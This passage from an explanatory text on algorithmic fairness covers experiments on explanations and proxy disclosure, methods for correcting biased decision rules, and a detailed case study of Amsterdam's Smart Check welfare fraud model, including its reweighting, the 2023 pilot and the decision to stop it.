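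Goyal and colleagues' experiment offers some support for telling people which features are proxies. Among participants who saw explanations, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.16 after they learned about both the bias and the women's colleges. But everyone learned about the bias before reviewing the second set of applicants, so practice could explain part of the change.

Participants who saw the explanation and both disclosures had a ratio only 0.03 higher than those who saw no explanation or disclosures, a difference that could be due to chance. The disclosures mainly undid the harm from the explanations. Some participants forgot which colleges were for women, and others noticed the bias but still agreed with the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

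Knowing about a proxy also isn't enough to show a person which decisions to change. Participants saw one applicant at a time, so even someone who wanted to accept more women had no easy way to choose the strongest women the model had rejected. And disclosure cannot settle a disagreement about values, such as the one among Dodge and colleagues' participants over the use of race.

Familiarity with the subject can create false confidence. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, people who already knew about fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard much better (a correlation of 0.51), but did not score significantly higher on the test. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. None of these experiments tested a long course with practice and feedback, which might work better than a page of disclosure or a short tutorial.

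### Presenting an explanation

An organisation that plans to give explanations to caseworkers should first test how they affect decisions. It can give the same cases to two sets of caseworkers, show explanations to only one set, and compare the two sets' selection rates and errors for each demographic group. Asking whether the explanations seem helpful or fair is not enough. If an explanation includes a known proxy, the organisation should label that feature as a proxy so that caseworkers don't have to remember it.

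A regulator needs to see outcomes for each group, and the system's accuracy next to that of a simple alternative, such as predicting that everyone will pass. High fairness ratings from users are poor evidence that a system is fair, since a company could raise them by choosing which words to highlight. Verheyden and colleagues recommend adding short comprehension questions to fairness tools, because people's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand.

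The most useful explanation for the person affected may be a statement of what would have changed the decision, including race or sex if either would have. When the model uses a proxy for race or sex, this statement might mention only a college or a postcode, so the person would also need outcome data for each group. These experiments asked people to judge decisions about strangers or invented applicants, and people may read an explanation differently when they have lost a loan or a job because of the decision.

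## Correcting a biased rule, and the Amsterdam welfare model

A remedy for a biased rule has to address the cause of the bias, but analysts often have to choose a remedy before they know the cause. Amsterdam had to do this when it tried to correct a model for screening welfare applications.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
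| Collect missing cases | The sample leaves out part of a group, or has outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision singled out | Cases picked independently of earlier decisions, ideally at random | The new labels contain the same errors |
| Correct or replace the label | Labels are wrong, or measure something other than what the decision is about | Independent assessors or a better measure | The new label has errors of its own |
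| Reweight the data | One group has too many or too few recorded positives | An assumption about the correct share | The true share is different, or the errors follow the recorded features |
| Constrain training | One group's positives are missing or mislabelled at random | Sound data from another group | The errors follow the recorded features |
| Edit a readable model | One feature has an effect that is wrong for the model's purpose | Outside knowledge of the right effect | Other features carry the same pattern |
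| Abandon the system | No remedy makes the rule good enough | Another way to make the decisions | The replacement is just as biased |

Collecting cases and correcting labels are slow and expensive because they bring in new information. A lender that wants to know whether rejected applicants would repay has to lend to some of them. Reweighting and constraints use only the existing sample, so an analyst can try them in an afternoon. However, they replace the missing information with an assumption. For example, the proof that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the right rule assumes that both groups have the same base rate.

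An analyst who doubts the labels should check them before trying any other remedy, because the usual tests of those remedies rely on the labels.

### Removing an attribute without strengthening its proxies

The table does not include deleting the sensitive attribute, because doing so often moves the bias to other features. In the invented town, the panel accepted 70% of group A and 30% of group B regardless of district, but a model trained without group membership scores people from North 24 points lower than people from South.

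*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, by Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues, proposes keeping the attribute during training and removing its effect afterwards. The analyst trains a full model f, then scores each person as a member of every group in turn and averages the results:

score(x) = p(A) × f(x, A) + p(B) × f(x, B)

where x stands for the person's other features and p for each group's share of the population. The score does not depend on the person's own group, so the model has no direct dependence. District does not take over the effect of membership either, because membership was available when the model learned the weight of district.

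In the town, everyone gets 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%. The gap between the groups' average scores was 40 points in the panel's decisions. Deleting membership reduces it to 14.4 points, and averaging over membership reduces it to zero. In the paper's loan example, where past interest rates followed β₀ − x₁ − z, averaging replaces the race variable z with its mean of zero and leaves β₀ − x₁.

The method keeps whatever effect the other features really had on past decisions. Suppose the panel had also favoured South by 10 points within each group. The averaged model would keep those 10 points, and the groups' average scores would differ by 6 points because more of group A lives in South. Somebody still has to decide whether district is a legitimate reason to score people differently.

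A legitimate feature, such as salary, may itself result from discrimination. If an employer underpaid some loan applicants because of their race, their salaries understate their skills. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest first applying the method to a model of salary, then using the corrected salary in the loan model. They warn that a company will still discriminate indirectly if it skips this step, deliberately or not.

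They compared the method with others on simulated data. When past decisions discriminated directly, deleting the attribute gave a correlated feature more influence as the correlation grew, while averaging kept that influence steady. They also simulated decisions that depended only on a legitimate feature correlated with the attribute. In that case, reweighting made the model use the attribute directly to offset the difference between the groups, and constrained training gave influence to a feature that had played no part in the decisions.

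On the Compas, German credit and Adult data, most of the other methods left a smaller gap in selection rates than averaging did. An analyst who wants equal selection rates would prefer one of those methods, although they were less accurate than averaging and either used the attribute or altered the influence of its proxies. These comparisons all used logistic regression, so they are weak evidence about more complex models. Averaging also requires knowing which group each person in the training sample belongs to, and some organisations do not record this information or are not allowed to use it.

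### Amsterdam's plan

The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer welfare algorithm.

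Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) to take over the caseworkers' initial screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of justified ones, and no bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

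The model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a readable curve for each feature. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model sent an application to investigators if its risk score was above 0.56.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. City officials admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

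The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients, did not. Its objections led the city to drop age and other features, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing so much personal data to find them was disproportionate.

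### The first test

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first four rows of the table give Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, and the last two are calculated from those figures. A positive is an application recorded as worth investigating, so a false positive is an applicant wrongly flagged.

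| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all not worth investigating) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied true positive rate | 44% | 59% |

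The base rate p follows from two ways of calculating the false positive share:

flagged × false discovery rate = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

For Dutch applicants, the left side is 34.58% × 39.60% = 13.7%. Dividing by 25.86% gives 1 − p = 53%, so p is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.7% ÷ 43.88% gives 1 − p = 40%, so p is 60%.

These base rates are shares of recorded labels, not estimates of how many applicants made errors. They depend on the same contestable judgments as the training sample. The experts re-examined only flagged applications, so the labels for everyone else came from caseworkers.

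Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The two groups' recorded base rates differed so much that, given the identity linking the error rates, no realistic model could equalise the true positive, false positive and false discovery rates together.

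The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted each group to carry the same burden of wrongful investigations. The measure is also practical because it needs reliable labels only for flagged people. But it made the gap look smaller, with non-Dutch applicants only 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, because fewer of them had a record of doing nothing wrong. If experts wrongly judged some flagged non-Dutch applications to be worth investigating, those cases counted as the model's successes, and the true gap was larger.

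The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training sample

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose a sample has 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled this way. A common formula is

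weight = share of the whole sample with the label ÷ share of the person's group with the label.

Half of the whole sample has the positive label, so each non-Western positive gets a weight of 50/60 = 0.83 and each non-Western negative a weight of 50/40 = 1.25. The 60 positives now count as 50 cases, and so do the 40 negatives. Western positives get a weight of 1.25 and Western negatives 0.83, so half of each group is now positive. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

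The formula assumes that the two groups should have the same share of positives. If investigators had mislabelled non-Western applicants, the weights could correct the group's total but not the individual labels. If the groups' true rates differed, the weights would introduce an error.

Smart Check did not use nationality, so the new weights could change only the effects of its 15 features. Those changes affect everyone with the same features, whatever their nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, whom the original model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, did even worse after reweighting. The shared features may explain this, but no published test isolates the cause. A city spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

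Reweighting worked on the measure the city had chosen, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, even when base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such a tradeoff mathematically guaranteed. For example, with the base rates above, a model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups would have false discovery rates of 12% and 8%. That gap, about 5 points before rounding, is smaller than the original model's 6, and the gap in false positive rates would be zero.

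Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. According to the journalists, it also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified than theirs.

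More than half of the training cases were positive, a far higher share than among ordinary applications, so the model's scores were probably too high for the people it screened. This could explain the extra flags. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem. A low threshold alone does not explain why the bias changed direction.

### What caused the bias?

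The city's comparison of the model before and after reweighting is good evidence that the new weights removed most of the gap in the earlier data. But the same reweighted model produced a different result in the pilot, so the explanation must involve the applications, the investigators' judgments or chance.

People who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants, in which case weights fitted to the older cases could have overcorrected. Investigators may also have judged applications differently once their decisions had consequences. Nobody has published a test that distinguishes between these possibilities.

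Chance is also hard to rule out from the percentages alone. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17% of the women, a rate about 22% higher for women. The statistic used earlier for the hiring models gives z = 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would give z = 2.1, which is just significant.

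The origin of the first model's bias is also uncertain. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud. Biased labels could therefore explain the gap between the recorded base rates.

Selective labels could produce the same gap even if every label were correct. Suppose 47 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 47 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants have applications that need investigating, and caseworkers find them all. Suppose caseworkers also refer 53 Dutch and 31 non-Dutch applicants who have done nothing wrong. Among investigated cases, 47% of Dutch applicants (47 of 100) and 60% of non-Dutch applicants (47 of 78) would then be labeled positive. A model trained on these cases would score non-Dutch applicants as riskier, although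 both groups are equally risky. This would fit the city's finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often, but it is also conjecture.

Correcting prejudiced labels requires reassessing them independently, while correcting selective labels requires cases that caseworkers did not choose. Reweighting can make the recorded shares equal in either situation, but it does not show which explanation is true.

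### What readability contributed

Because the model was readable, officials and outsiders could see exactly how each of the 15 features affected an applicant's score. The journalists could enter the details of an invented applicant and follow the calculation. Anyone could confirm that nationality and gender were not inputs. The Participation Council could object to the use of age because the city had told it which features the model used, but a city can also disclose the features of an opaque model.

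The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. The curves alone could not show this difference, because it also depends on how assets, addresses and previous benefits differ between the groups. With data on each group, the city could have calculated how much each feature contributed to the gap in average scores, and then considered editing the curves responsible.

Even that calculation would not have shown which flags were wrong. Only comparing the investigators' findings across groups revealed the gap in wrongful flags. The curves also did not show that the reversal was coming, because the model stayed the same while the results changed.

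### The city's account and the journalists'

Openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes its research, reports that in the pilot the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the model as both biased and ineffective.

The accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. If the model led to more investigations and the share that found a problem barely changed, the number of wrongful investigations must have risen. The accounts may rest on different comparisons. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, any comparison between the two had to use different applicants from an earlier period. The Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a person reviewed each application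 alongside the model.

The journalists and the city disagree less about bias. The journalists report which groups the model wrongly flagged more often, while the city evaluated whether those differences prove discrimination. A 22% difference in the pilot could be real but still too uncertain to prove discrimination.

The city's earlier, more confident claims are still public. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but also includes the city's statement that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. That statement describes the analysis before the pilot.

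The journalists' evidence has limits too. European data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but they had to trust the city. Officials could not recreate the original split into training and test cases, and their new figures for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Readers also cannot answer de Zwart's question about migrant women from separate totals for women and for non-Dutch applicants.

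### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

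City officials had required certainty that the model would not discriminate unintentionally, which no test of 1,600 applications can provide. Their caseworkers did not meet that standard either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, points out that stopping it meant returning to a process that had its own biases. The city lost little by stopping if, as the journalists report, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding errors. If the city's account of the model's performance is right, the case for stopping was weaker, and another trial with a higher threshold and parallel screening by caseworkers could have been worthwhile.

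Some critics would reject the model even if it passed such a trial. De Zwart objects to judging people by what others did in the past, and asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International wants governments banned from using risk-profiling algorithms, and public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International: stop met risicoprofilering* (2026), an article in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that examines such algorithms, would allow their use in welfare under strict conditions.

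After abandoning the model, the city still had to find out how biased its own staff were. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks could supply the cases missing from the model's training sample and would show how often each group's claims contain errors when nobody has chosen whom to investigate. Investigators would still have to judge every group by the same standard, and the city would need to know which group each person belongs to. According to the letter, the city neither asks about nor records applicants' religion or origin.
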